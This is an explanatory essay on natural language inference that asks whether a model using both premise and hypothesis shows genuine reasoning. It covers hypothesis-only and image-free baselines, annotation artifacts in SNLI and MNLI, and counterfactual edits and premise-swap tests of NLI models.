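# Does using the full input show that a model is reasoning? Necessary and sufficient conditions for genuine inference

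## What do "necessary condition", "full input" and "genuine inference" mean here?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, are related. The label is "entailment" if the premise entails the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it contradicts it, and "neutral" if it does neither. Researchers have tested computer programs on this task since the mid-2000s, at first under the name "recognizing textual entailment," and have mostly treated it as a test of understanding. Today the programs are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, and people hope such tests will show whether a model reasons.

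A correct label doesn't show that a model inferred it from the premise. If the word "nobody" appears mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premises, a model can guess "contradiction" whenever it appears, without using the premise. So researchers check whether a model uses both texts, since a model that ignores the premise isn't really working out what follows from it. It is much less clear what passing this check shows, and the researchers who called using both texts a necessary condition declined to say what would be sufficient.

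NLI is an old task by the standards of the field, but researchers still use it. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) described the first large NLI dataset as saturated, meaning that large language models now score so well on it that they have little room to improve. They still found it useful for studying how robust models are. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026) used NLI to look for gaps in the knowledge and reasoning of six models from Google, Meta and Microsoft.

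### The task and its datasets

That first large dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Their instructions to the people who wrote it include an example of each label. The premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field."

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors, so if the caption is true, this is too.
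- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the caption leaves both open.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." The same dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

The contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same dogs at the same moment. Suppose one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but are neutral if they could describe different boats. Bowman and colleagues pointed out that assuming every pair describes a single event gives silly results, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch. Treating both sentences as descriptions of the same photo avoids most of these problems.

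About 2,500 paid online workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote three sentences: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, four other people also labeled the pair, and a label with at least three of the five votes became the official, or "gold," label. About 98% of these pairs got a gold label, but all five votes agreed on only 58%. For instance, people split over whether a smiling woman in a costume must be "a happy woman in a fairy costume," with three votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction.

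Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, applied nearly the same method to text other than captions. Their dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres that include telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Workers read a line and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The pairs are more varied than those based on captions, and often less tidy. For example, "I am a lacto-vegetarian" is paired with "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The gold label is neutral, though one annotator thought the second sentence was entailed.

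Someone paid to invent a false sentence for every caption, and working quickly, will fall back on habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that SNLI's workers often wrote a contradiction by having somebody sleep, since sleeping rules out almost any activity. Workers also often added a purpose to make a neutral hypothesis, like the stick in the instructions' example, and the researchers suspected that the example itself had encouraged some of these habits. An artifact is a pattern like these that predicts the label but isn't part of the task the dataset is meant to represent. A shortcut is a rule that uses an artifact to get right answers. Models that see only the hypothesis, one type of partial-input baseline, do much better than guessing on both datasets.

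Not every NLI dataset has this origin. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) sorts ten datasets by whether people wrote the hypotheses, people only judged ready-made pairs, or researchers automatically converted data from other tasks. SNLI and MNLI were the only two of the first type, and also the largest.

"Entails" has a looser meaning in this task than in logic, because the workers could use their knowledge of the world as well as the line they were given. Korman, Mack and colleagues quote the standard definition in *Defining Textual Entailment*, on which a text (T) entails a hypothesis (H) if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most probably true." By that standard, "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France," although this follows logically only with the added premise that Paris is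 in France. They argue that the definition needs revising because readers can infer things that the text does not entail. For example, someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" can infer that she is reading something. Their own definition requires that a typical reader *would be justified* in inferring the hypothesis from the text.

Either way, the label records a relation between two texts, not how any reader or model arrived at it.

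### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition must hold if a claim is true, so its absence refutes the claim. A sufficient condition guarantees that the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a locked front door. Using my key is necessary for opening the door without force, so if I opened it that way, I used the key. Using the key is not sufficient, because someone may have bolted the door from inside.

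The corresponding claim about models is that *if a model infers, it uses the full input*. The full input is every part of an example that the task intends the answer to depend on. In ordinary NLI, that means the premise and the hypothesis. Defeasible NLI adds a third sentence, an update, and the model judges whether it makes the hypothesis more or less likely. In an example from Srikanth and Rudinger, the premise is that people are sitting around a rectangular table, the hypothesis is that they have a work meeting, and the update is that they are toddlers. The full input is all three sentences. It never includes everything the answer depends on, since the reader also has to know that toddlers don't have work meetings. A model *uses* a sentence only if its answer depends on what the sentence says.

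Four arguments can start from this conditional, and two of them are valid.

| Argument | About the door | About the model | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming the antecedent (*modus ponens*) | I opened it, so I used the key | It infers, so it uses the full input | Yes |
| Denying the consequent (*modus tollens*) | I did not use the key, so I did not open it | It does not use the full input, so it does not infer | Yes |
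| Affirming the consequent | I used the key, so I opened it | It uses the full input, so it infers | No |
| Denying the antecedent | I did not open it, so I did not use the key | It does not infer, so it does not use the full input | No |

*Modus ponens* is of little practical use here because nobody can directly observe whether the model infers. *Modus tollens* makes a test of input use worth running, because a clear failure counts against inference. The tempting mistake is affirming the consequent, which here means concluding that a model infers because it passes the test. A model that answered "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise would have to consult both texts, but it would only be matching words. One such rival explanation, a way of passing the test without genuine inference, is enough to show that the argument is invalid. A sceptic who is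 convinced on other grounds that a model does not reason would be denying the antecedent if they concluded from this that it ignores the premise.

"Valid" means only that the conclusion follows from the premises. If inference does not require the full input, then even a *modus tollens* argument based on that requirement proves nothing about a model.

In textbook logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so any true statement counts as a necessary condition of any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that the sun's being made of gas would be necessary for elephants to have four legs. People who write about models mean something stronger, that depending on both texts is part of doing the task, much as turning the key is part of opening the door. This claim is easier to dispute because it needs a supporting reason, and it isn't enough to list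 cases where models that did the task also happened to depend on both texts.

### Two sentences, four years apart

The claim comes from two papers that share an author, Rachel Rudinger. In the first, Poliak and colleagues were responding to the temptation to claim that a system that scores well on an NLI dataset has understood language, or at least the logical relation between the two sentences. They proposed an obvious "necessary, or at least desired condition" for such claims: interesting NLI should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. They did not try to prescribe sufficient conditions.

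The hedged wording "at least desired" leaves room for cases in which ignoring the premise is acceptable. The paper describes one such case, in which a system that sees only the hypothesis may be relying on knowledge about the world. One of the datasets in the survey contains the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes," which a biologist could call true without reading a premise. Poliak and colleagues allowed that this might count as language understanding of a sort, though it goes against the spirit of NLI. They worried instead about a system whose "background knowledge" consisted of statistical quirks in the data.

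Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, made counterfactual edits to NLI examples by rewriting the premise so that the correct label changed, while keeping the hypothesis fixed. The models' answers mostly changed too. They concluded that such models "can and do meet the *necessary* condition of leveraging the full input," but said they would not attempt to define the sufficient conditions for "true inference" (their quotation marks).

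So the 2018 paper offers a standard that a model could fail, and the 2022 paper reports models that pass it. Neither paper takes the step that the table marks as invalid, but a reader who remembers only that the models passed may well take it.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) used the same formula for a different property, logical consistency. They broke hypotheses into small statements and tested whether a model's verdicts on the parts were consistent with its verdict on the whole. For example, if a premise entails "two men cut grass," it must also entail that there are two people. They wrote that this consistency gives "necessary, but not sufficient, evidence" that a model has understood the situation.

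### Claims about a dataset, a model or a kind of model

The claim "NLI models use the premise" could be about a dataset, a single trained model, or a whole kind of model, and each version needs different evidence.

The claim that many SNLI labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone is about the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts make no individual example incorrect; the problem is how often certain words occur with certain labels across the dataset. Such artifacts let a model take a shortcut, but only tests on a particular model can support the claim that it took one.

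Claims about a kind of model are harder still, because two models of the same kind can behave very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a widely used language model from Google, on MNLI. All the copies started from the same BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small classifier on top, which outputs the label. On ordinary MNLI examples the copies behaved much alike, with every one scoring between 83.6% and 84.8% and any two giving the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

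The researchers then tested pairs in which the subject and object are swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor," though the words are identical. Accuracy ranged from 0% for the worst copy to 66.2% for the best, where guessing would give 50%. A team that had trained only one copy could have reported either that BERT ignores word order or that it is somewhat sensitive to it, and could not have told from the MNLI score which report was due to luck.

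Those hundred copies all started from the same pretrained BERT. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 BERTs from scratch, varying the random starting weights and the order of the training text. They argue that an experiment on one trained model supports conclusions about that model, while researchers usually want conclusions about the procedure that produced it, meaning the design, the data and the training method. To draw conclusions about the procedure, they average a score over many training runs. They estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly sampling, with replacement, from both the runs and the test examples, and recomputing the average each time. Training many models takes a lot of computation, and Sellam and colleagues note that most published results are based on a few publicly released models.

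The 2022 title, for example, refers to "NLI models" in general, but the edited examples were tested on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, after it was trained on SNLI and on a defeasible NLI dataset. The finding may well hold more widely, but the experiment does not establish that. The conditional applies most naturally to a single answer: if the model inferred *this* label, it used both texts to get it. But Srikanth and Rudinger report that their models overcame the artifacts "in many, but not all, cases," so saying that a model "meets the condition" is shorthand for a success rate.

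### A provisional meaning for "genuine inference"

For now, "genuine inference" means reaching an answer because the given texts entail or support it. The important word is "because." *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016) describes someone looking for their keys who believes that the keys are in their bag or their jacket, and that they are not in the jacket, and concludes that they are in the bag. The first two beliefs could also cause the third through a brute process that involves no reasoning, and the conclusion would be just as true.

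Philosophers disagree about what more the "because" requires. Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason, so we would look in a model for a representation of one sentence as supporting another. McHugh and Way reject this requirement, partly because children and animals seem to reason without a concept of support. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, look instead for moves between thoughts that follow logical rules, conscious or not, and that differ from mere association. In a model, we would then look for such a rule operating.

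## What does it show when a model succeeds with part of the input missing?

A model cannot infer an answer from a premise it never saw, so if it still gets the label right, it must have done so some other way. Researchers test how often this can happen by hiding part of the input and measuring the model's accuracy.

### How a partial-input baseline works

Researchers first decide which part of the input to keep, and the choice depends on the task. In NLI they usually keep the hypothesis because, in the largest datasets, it is the sentence that paid workers wrote. The premise alone would be little help in SNLI, because the workers wrote one hypothesis of each type for every caption. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) describes a Polish test for models that accept both images and text. One version leaves out the image, and another leaves out the question, leaving only the image and the possible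 answers in multiple-choice items.

Researchers then remove the other part from both the training and test examples and train a new model on what remains. They need a new model because one trained on pairs has never been given a hypothesis on its own, so its answers to one could be arbitrary. A model trained on hypotheses alone can learn whatever patterns they contain. Poliak and colleagues modified InferSent, a neural network that did well on NLI at the time, to take one sentence as input instead of two.

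Finally, they compare the new model's accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. A raw score means little without this comparison. On a dataset about adjectives, Poliak and colleagues' model labeled 85.3% of the test hypotheses correctly, but giving every hypothesis the same label would have scored just as well. The model's 69.0% on SNLI is lower but much more informative, because always guessing the most common label there gives only 34.3%.

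Poliak and colleagues did this for ten datasets in 2018, and their model beat the commonest label on six of them.

| Dataset | Hypotheses | Hypothesis-only model | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers' sentences about photo captions | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | Workers' sentences about varied texts | about 55% | about 35% |
| SPR | Statements about the participants in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
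| SciTail | School science statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Machine-written guesses about everyday situations | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Sentences with a word swapped | 61.1% | 57.5% |

On the other four datasets, the model always gave the most common label. On SPR, it beat the best published system that read both sentences, which had scored 80.6%. On SNLI, the best such system scored 89.3%, higher than the model, so reading the premise still helped.

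Poliak and colleagues recommended the baseline for all new datasets, and recent dataset papers do report it, though not always in its full form. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports a large drop when models see only the hypothesis. But those models were trained on hypotheses from a different dataset, so they could only learn patterns that the two datasets share. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, skips the training and gives hypotheses alone to two ready-made language models. They got F1 scores of 21 to 29, where random guessing would get about 33. F1 combines how many cases of a label a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. A model that answered "neutral" every time would also score badly, however many artifacts the dataset had. Even when a properly trained baseline fails, the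 dataset may still have artifacts that a better model might find.

### Give-away words

To find out what their model had learned, Poliak and colleagues counted words. For each word and label, they computed

p(label | word) = (number of hypotheses with that word and that label) ÷ (number of hypotheses with that word).

In one count of SNLI hypotheses, "sleeping" occurs 108 times, and 88% of those occurrences, about 95, are in hypotheses labelled as contradictions. If the word were unrelated to the label, the number would be about 36. "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in a contradiction.

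A high score isn't enough to make a word useful, though. "Opposing" has a perfect score for entailment, but it occurs only five times. If the three labels are equally common, a word unrelated to any of them that occurs five times will have the same label every time in about one case in 81, and English has many rare words. For this reason, Poliak and colleagues listed the high-scoring words by how often they occur. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating a related measure, which stops rare words from reaching the top of the list. They found that even the most informative words are not very frequent, so a model needs to learn many of them to do well. The model can still be simple. An off-the-shelf classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighboring words got 67.0% on SNLI and between 52% and 54% on MNLI.

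They traced many of the words to shortcuts workers took to write quickly. To write something that must be true, a worker can replace "dog" with "animal," "guitar" with "instrument" or an exact number with "at least." For something that might be true, they can add a detail the photo doesn't settle, such as that somebody is tall or that a game is their favorite. "Cat" is a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length also helps predict the label, since about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

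None of this works on a dataset whose words are spread more evenly over the labels. In MPE, where the hypotheses are simplified captions, the most frequent word on the list for contradiction is "sitting," which scores only 0.51, and the hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most common label.

Some clues, such as bad grammar, don't show up in word counts. Many of the false hypotheses in FN+ were made by swapping in a wrong word, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations." When Poliak and colleagues read samples of the model's correct answers, 88% of the hypotheses it had called entailed were grammatical, against 20% of those it had called not entailed. A model could therefore do well on FN+ by spotting bad English. On SPR, by contrast, the model correctly accepted that some experts were sentient and rejected that a campaign was, which takes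 some knowledge of the world, as the chromosome example did. Whether using such knowledge can count as reasoning is a question for later.

### Language models have habits too

Hurried workers may cause the artifacts, but replacing them with language models did not remove the artifacts in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024). Proebsting and Poliak had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses using SNLI's original instructions and a third of its training premises. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 96% of GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% of Llama's and 86% of Mistral's, compared with 72% of those written by SNLI's human workers.

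The labels were mostly correct, but the hypotheses were repetitive. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand and agreed with 94% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI. However, the word "swimming" occurs over 16,000 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, 92% of the time in a contradiction, which comes to about a third of all the contradictions it wrote. The exact phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times. Mistral often wrote about people sitting on a bench instead, and "sitting" and "couch," both from the example in the instructions, were among the words that gave away its labels.

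GPT-4's habits in writing hypotheses also overlap with people's. A BERT model trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on new human-written ones. GPT-4 seems to have written a more predictable version of the same dataset.

### Questions about missing pictures

The same problem affects vision-language models, which answer questions about images or videos. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of the time (two versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, two of them about video. The models got every question once with the images and once without, and weren't told that anything was missing. On average, they kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. On individual benchmarks they kept 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top of that range.

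Unlike Poliak and colleagues, they did not train new models for this test, and their percentages make no allowance for guessing. One of the benchmarks consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans and tossed a coin without them would "keep" 71% of its accuracy while knowing nothing. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting chance from both scores:

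share kept = (accuracy without image − chance) ÷ (accuracy with image − chance).

The corrected ratio for the coin-tosser is zero. When Ye and colleagues tested a small vision-language model on two benchmarks, BLINK and MathVerse, the plain ratios were almost the same, at 0.83 and 0.85, but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. If chance is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, the corrected ratio for SNLI in 2018 is 0.63, although the two scores come from different models. Asadi and colleagues' 70–80% would also shrink, probably by quite different amounts on different benchmarks.

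Their most striking result doesn't depend on the ratio. Asadi and colleagues took a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and trained it on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with all the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model was released before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers. This is a true partial-input baseline, because the model was trained on the partial input. It had learned to use clues in the questions and answer options. It can't read X-rays at all, so its score doesn't show that it reads them better than a radiologist.

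Newer models have since replaced all four models in the first test. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images, after removing or revising questions they found could be answered from the text alone. Without the images, Gemini 4 Argon fell from 54.9% to 31.4% and GPT-6 Astra from 53.7% to 19.9%. Across all 28 models, correct answers fell from 11,102 to 6,570 out of 31,248, though for ten models the runs with and without images also differed in details such as the format of the answer options.

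Astra scored lower partly because it often declined to answer. In 48% of cases it pointed out that the image was missing and gave no answer, which Han and colleagues counted as wrong. Gemini did this less than 1% of the time. On the remaining questions, Astra was correct about 38% of the time. A score without images therefore depends on how often a model guesses, as well as on how much the text reveals. It also depends on the instructions. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse in most categories than when they didn't mention the missing image.

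On another benchmark, Astra could answer very few questions without the images and videos. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* about things people grasp at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models answer in their own words instead of choosing from options. Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, and it answered only four questions correctly on all three attempts without them. It scored about the same with images on the laboratory questions, but it kept over a third of that accuracy without them, compared with about an eighth here. Since the model is the same, much of the difference must come from the questions.

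Models can answer many questions about videos they have not seen, even though the answer can depend on what happens over several minutes. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models only the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2%, 61.1% and 63.4%, where random choice would give 25.0%, 9.8% and 19.8%. Some questions more or less contain the answer (a cookie becomes "more colorful" after somebody decorates it). Others need only general knowledge (a person climbing down a cliff relies on a rope) or elimination (people pour cooking oil into a wok, not onto the floor). Sometimes a model describes a video it has not seen and happens to be right, as when it says that a cat is grooming itself.

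Zhang and colleagues conclude that 40–60% of the questions in such benchmarks are answerable from text alone. That is a little high, because it counts lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to some of the questions on the first benchmark and picks at random among four options on the rest, a score of 58.2% means that it knows about 44%. Its creators had tried to remove such questions using the best model they had at the time, but newer models can answer more of them. Without the video, GPT-4o got 47.0% on the same questions, 11 points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro. A partial-input score is therefore a lower limit on how much the remaining text reveals, since the score can rise without any change to the benchmark.

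Models can also answer many questions in image benchmarks without the image. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks with the images removed. They had each model answer every question eight times, which makes a lucky streak less likely, and averaged the results. Accuracy reached 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. They discarded 40.7% of all the questions because the models answered them correctly too often, with a cutoff of more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions and more than 50% for the rest.

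*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser count, in which 46.1% of the questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. (Five independent random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 76% of the time.) More usefully, the paper also reports how much accuracy the image added in each of ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. The gain ranged from about 1 percentage point to 77.

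### What a blind model can't tell us about a sighted one

A hypothesis-only score of 69% on SNLI shows that a model can get 69% of those labels right without the premises. This is a fact about the dataset, so it does not show how a model given both sentences reaches its answers. That model may still use the premise, even on examples it could have answered without it.

It is tempting to reply that training will lead a model to the easier method. Ahmed and colleagues worked out how much the usual training objective favors using the image. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The lowest average loss a model can reach while ignoring the image is H(A | Q), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. If it uses the image as well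 as possible, the lowest is H(A | Q, V). The difference between them,

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

is the information that the image adds to the question.

Suppose the text settles the answer to nine questions in ten, and the rest each have two equally likely answers that only the image can decide between. A perfect model that uses the image has a loss of 0, while the best possible model that ignores it loses one bit on a tenth of the questions, or 0.1 bits on average. When the difference is that small, a low loss can't show which kind of model the training has produced. The loss formula alone allows either, though Ahmed and colleagues think that other features of training push models toward ignoring the image.

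Gururangan and colleagues then tested models that had both sentences. They called the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly "easy" and the others "hard," and ran three leading NLI models of the time on each group. The best model got 93.4% of the easy SNLI examples right and 72.7% of the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The drop of about 20 points does suggest some reliance, but the hard examples may be difficult for other reasons too. The best model also got almost three quarters of the hard examples right, and since the hypothesis-only classifier had gotten all of those wrong, the model was doing something the classifier did not.

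Ye and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a gray rectangle. The model's score on new problems, shown with their diagrams, rose from 17.5% to about 30%. This was roughly half the improvement that training with the real diagrams gave. When they also replaced the test diagrams with gray rectangles, the same trained model solved only about 10%. So a model can learn a good deal from these problems without their diagrams and still depend on diagrams to solve new ones.

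## If a model could ignore the premise, does it?

Srikanth and Rudinger use a thought experiment to explain why a hypothesis-only score doesn't show whether a model given the premise ignores it. Suppose a person learns a task from examples that happen to allow cheating. If the teacher hides the relevant context, the person can only learn to cheat, but a person who sees the context may still learn to do the task properly. To find out which a model has learned, researchers have to test the model trained on complete examples.

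To test whether a model ignores the premise, it is better to keep the input complete and change what one part of it says than to delete the premise and see whether the answer stays the same. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, explain why deletion works badly for a model that has only seen premise-hypothesis pairs. If the model answers "contradiction" both with and without the premise, it may be ignoring premises, or it may just happen to output "contradiction" for strange inputs. If the answer changes, the cause may be the missing information or the odd format. This doubt is smaller for the vision-language models that Asadi and colleagues tested without images, since those models have seen plenty of text without pictures.

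### Confidence with and without the premise

In 2022, before trying such changes, Srikanth and Rudinger made a simpler comparison between models trained on full and partial inputs. They trained two RoBERTa models on SNLI, one on whole pairs and one on hypotheses alone. They trained another two on defeasible NLI, where the partial-input model saw only the update. For each test example, they compared the probabilities the full-input and partial-input models gave the correct label. They also calibrated the models, adjusting the probabilities so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, but this made little difference.

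On SNLI, the partial-input model got 70% of the labels right and the full-input model got 91%. On defeasible NLI, the figures were 65% and 82%. The full-input models also tended to give the correct label a higher probability than the partial-input models did. If the full-input models had learned to ignore the context, the two sets of probabilities should have been similar.

The paper's accuracy table marks the partial-input row "(C)", for context, which suggests that the model received only the premise. According to the text, the baseline receives only the "target" (the hypothesis or the update) and ignores the context. The text must be right, at least for SNLI, because its premises alone give almost no clue to the correct label.

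This first experiment is only suggestive. It compares two separately trained models, and the full-input model's advantage could come mostly from examples without artifacts. On examples where the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the label, both models may be confident and correct, so the comparison can't show whether the full-input model used the premise.

### Rewriting the context by hand

The second experiment uses those examples. Srikanth and Rudinger picked test examples that a crude method, either the partial-input RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model, had labeled correctly. The bag-of-words model saw the whole input, but only as a collection of words and phrases up to four words long.

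One of the researchers then made the counterfactual edits by hand. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field, so the label is "contradiction." In the new premise, she is sitting on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the label becomes "entailment." A model that uses only the hypothesis must give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong at least once.

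They made 300 such edits to SNLI, 50 for each of the six possible label changes. For another 300 examples, from the part of the defeasible NLI dataset that builds on SNLI, they rewrote the hypothesis and kept the premise and update. In one example, the premise is that a concert audience is sitting in the dark, the hypothesis is that the concert is at night, and the update is that the windows have blackout curtains. The update makes the hypothesis less likely, but makes it more likely once the hypothesis is changed to a daytime concert. The other researcher labeled the edited examples without seeing the old or intended labels. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for defeasible NLI, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

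They did not retrain the full-input models before testing them on the edited examples.

| Original label | New label | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Strengthener | Weakener | 75% |
| Weakener | Strengthener | 76% |

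The paper describes the models as "consistently achieving above 70% accuracy." That is true of the SNLI average (73%) and seven of the eight rows, but the model got only 21 of 50 (42%) right on neutral examples turned into entailments. The margin of error on 50 examples is about 14 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain how far this row falls below the rest. The figures are also the best of five training runs, so a typical run would presumably have done a little worse.

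Srikanth and Rudinger do point out the weak row in an appendix and show that the model often kept answering "neutral." One possible reason is that workers often made hypotheses neutral by adding a detail, so the model may have learned to treat such details as a sign of "neutral" even when the new premise confirms them. It may also draw the line between "neutral" and "entailment" in a different place from the annotators, who did not always agree about it themselves. The premise still made some difference here. A model that got every original example right and ignored the edits would have scored 0%, because the edits made every original label wrong.

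The same arithmetic helps explain why the bag-of-words model scored 16% on the edited SNLI examples and 24.3% on the defeasible ones, far below the 33% and 50% expected from guessing. Srikanth and Rudinger ran it to check that the edits had not introduced simple word clues, and the low scores support that. But many of the examples were in the set because this model had been right about the original label. On those examples, it was wrong whenever it kept its original answer. The scores show that it rarely adjusted to the edits, but they overstate how poorly it would do on new examples of similar difficulty.

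On most of the defeasible examples, the full-input model also became less confident in the old label after the edit. On a small group it stayed confident in that label, and Srikanth and Rudinger suspect that artifacts subtler than single words outweighed the context.

They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs," which show that a full-input model *might* be ignoring something important, but not that it is. The experiment supports this well. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), which studies artifacts in hypotheses written by language models, cites their work for the broader claim that NLI models still use the premise in practice. The experiment tested only RoBERTa, so it can't establish that claim.

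### Swapping in a random premise

Editing by hand is slow, so Elazar and colleagues found a way to do without it. Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test replaces the premise with one from a randomly chosen example in the same dataset. "The other men were shuffled around" might then follow "The dog barked." Two unrelated sentences should get the label "neutral," so the test uses only pairs that the model had first labeled as something else. It tries five random premises for each hypothesis and computes

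attentiveness = (swapped pairs on which the answer changes) ÷ (all swapped pairs).

The test depends on random sentences being unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset they used and found that the label should have changed in all of the NLI pairs. They left out SNLI because it failed the same check, with "neutral" correct for only 70% of pairs. SNLI's captions are mostly about a man, a woman or some children, and its annotators assumed that both sentences described the same scene, so a man standing at a chalkboard contradicts a person hiking over rough ground. The test therefore provides no direct evidence about SNLI, the dataset at the center of the 2022 experiments.

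The results depended heavily on the dataset. On RTE, a small, early textual entailment dataset with two labels, trained models changed 97% to 100% of their answers. On WANLI, a newer dataset that people and a language model wrote together, they changed about 98% to 100%. On MNLI, they changed 47% to 82%.

| Model | MNLI accuracy (base / large) | Answers changed (base / large) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.5% / 86.3% | 74.6% / 64.3% |
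| RoBERTa | 86.8% / 90.1% | 73.4% / 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 90.0% / 91.3% | 78.8% / 68.6% |
| T5 | 85.8% / 89.3% | 81.3% / 71.5% |
| T5 v1.1 | 60.9% / 90.5% | 46.9% / 79.4% |
| Flan-T5 | 86.1% / 90.4% | 81.8% / 77.1% |

The lowest score, 46.9%, comes from a model that had barely learned the task. Its accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 56.4% for a version trained only on hypotheses. Excluding that model, the scores range from 64% to 82%, so swapping in an irrelevant premise still left roughly a fifth to a third of the answers unchanged. Except for T5 v1.1, the larger version of each model was more accurate on MNLI but less sensitive to the premise, a drop that accuracy alone would not have shown.

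MNLI also has the strongest artifacts of the three datasets. The best hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label by 26 points on MNLI, compared with about 10 on RTE and 7 on WANLI. The partial-input baseline is a rough guide to how much a full-input model will neglect when the baseline is weak, since models trained on such datasets mostly used the full input, but not when it is strong. On SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about short passages, models given the question and an unrelated passage with the answer inserted at a random place could pick out the answer up to 98.5% of the time, though the inserted answer may be easy to spot. Yet models trained on the full input switched to "no answer" at least 97.6% of the time when the passage was swapped.

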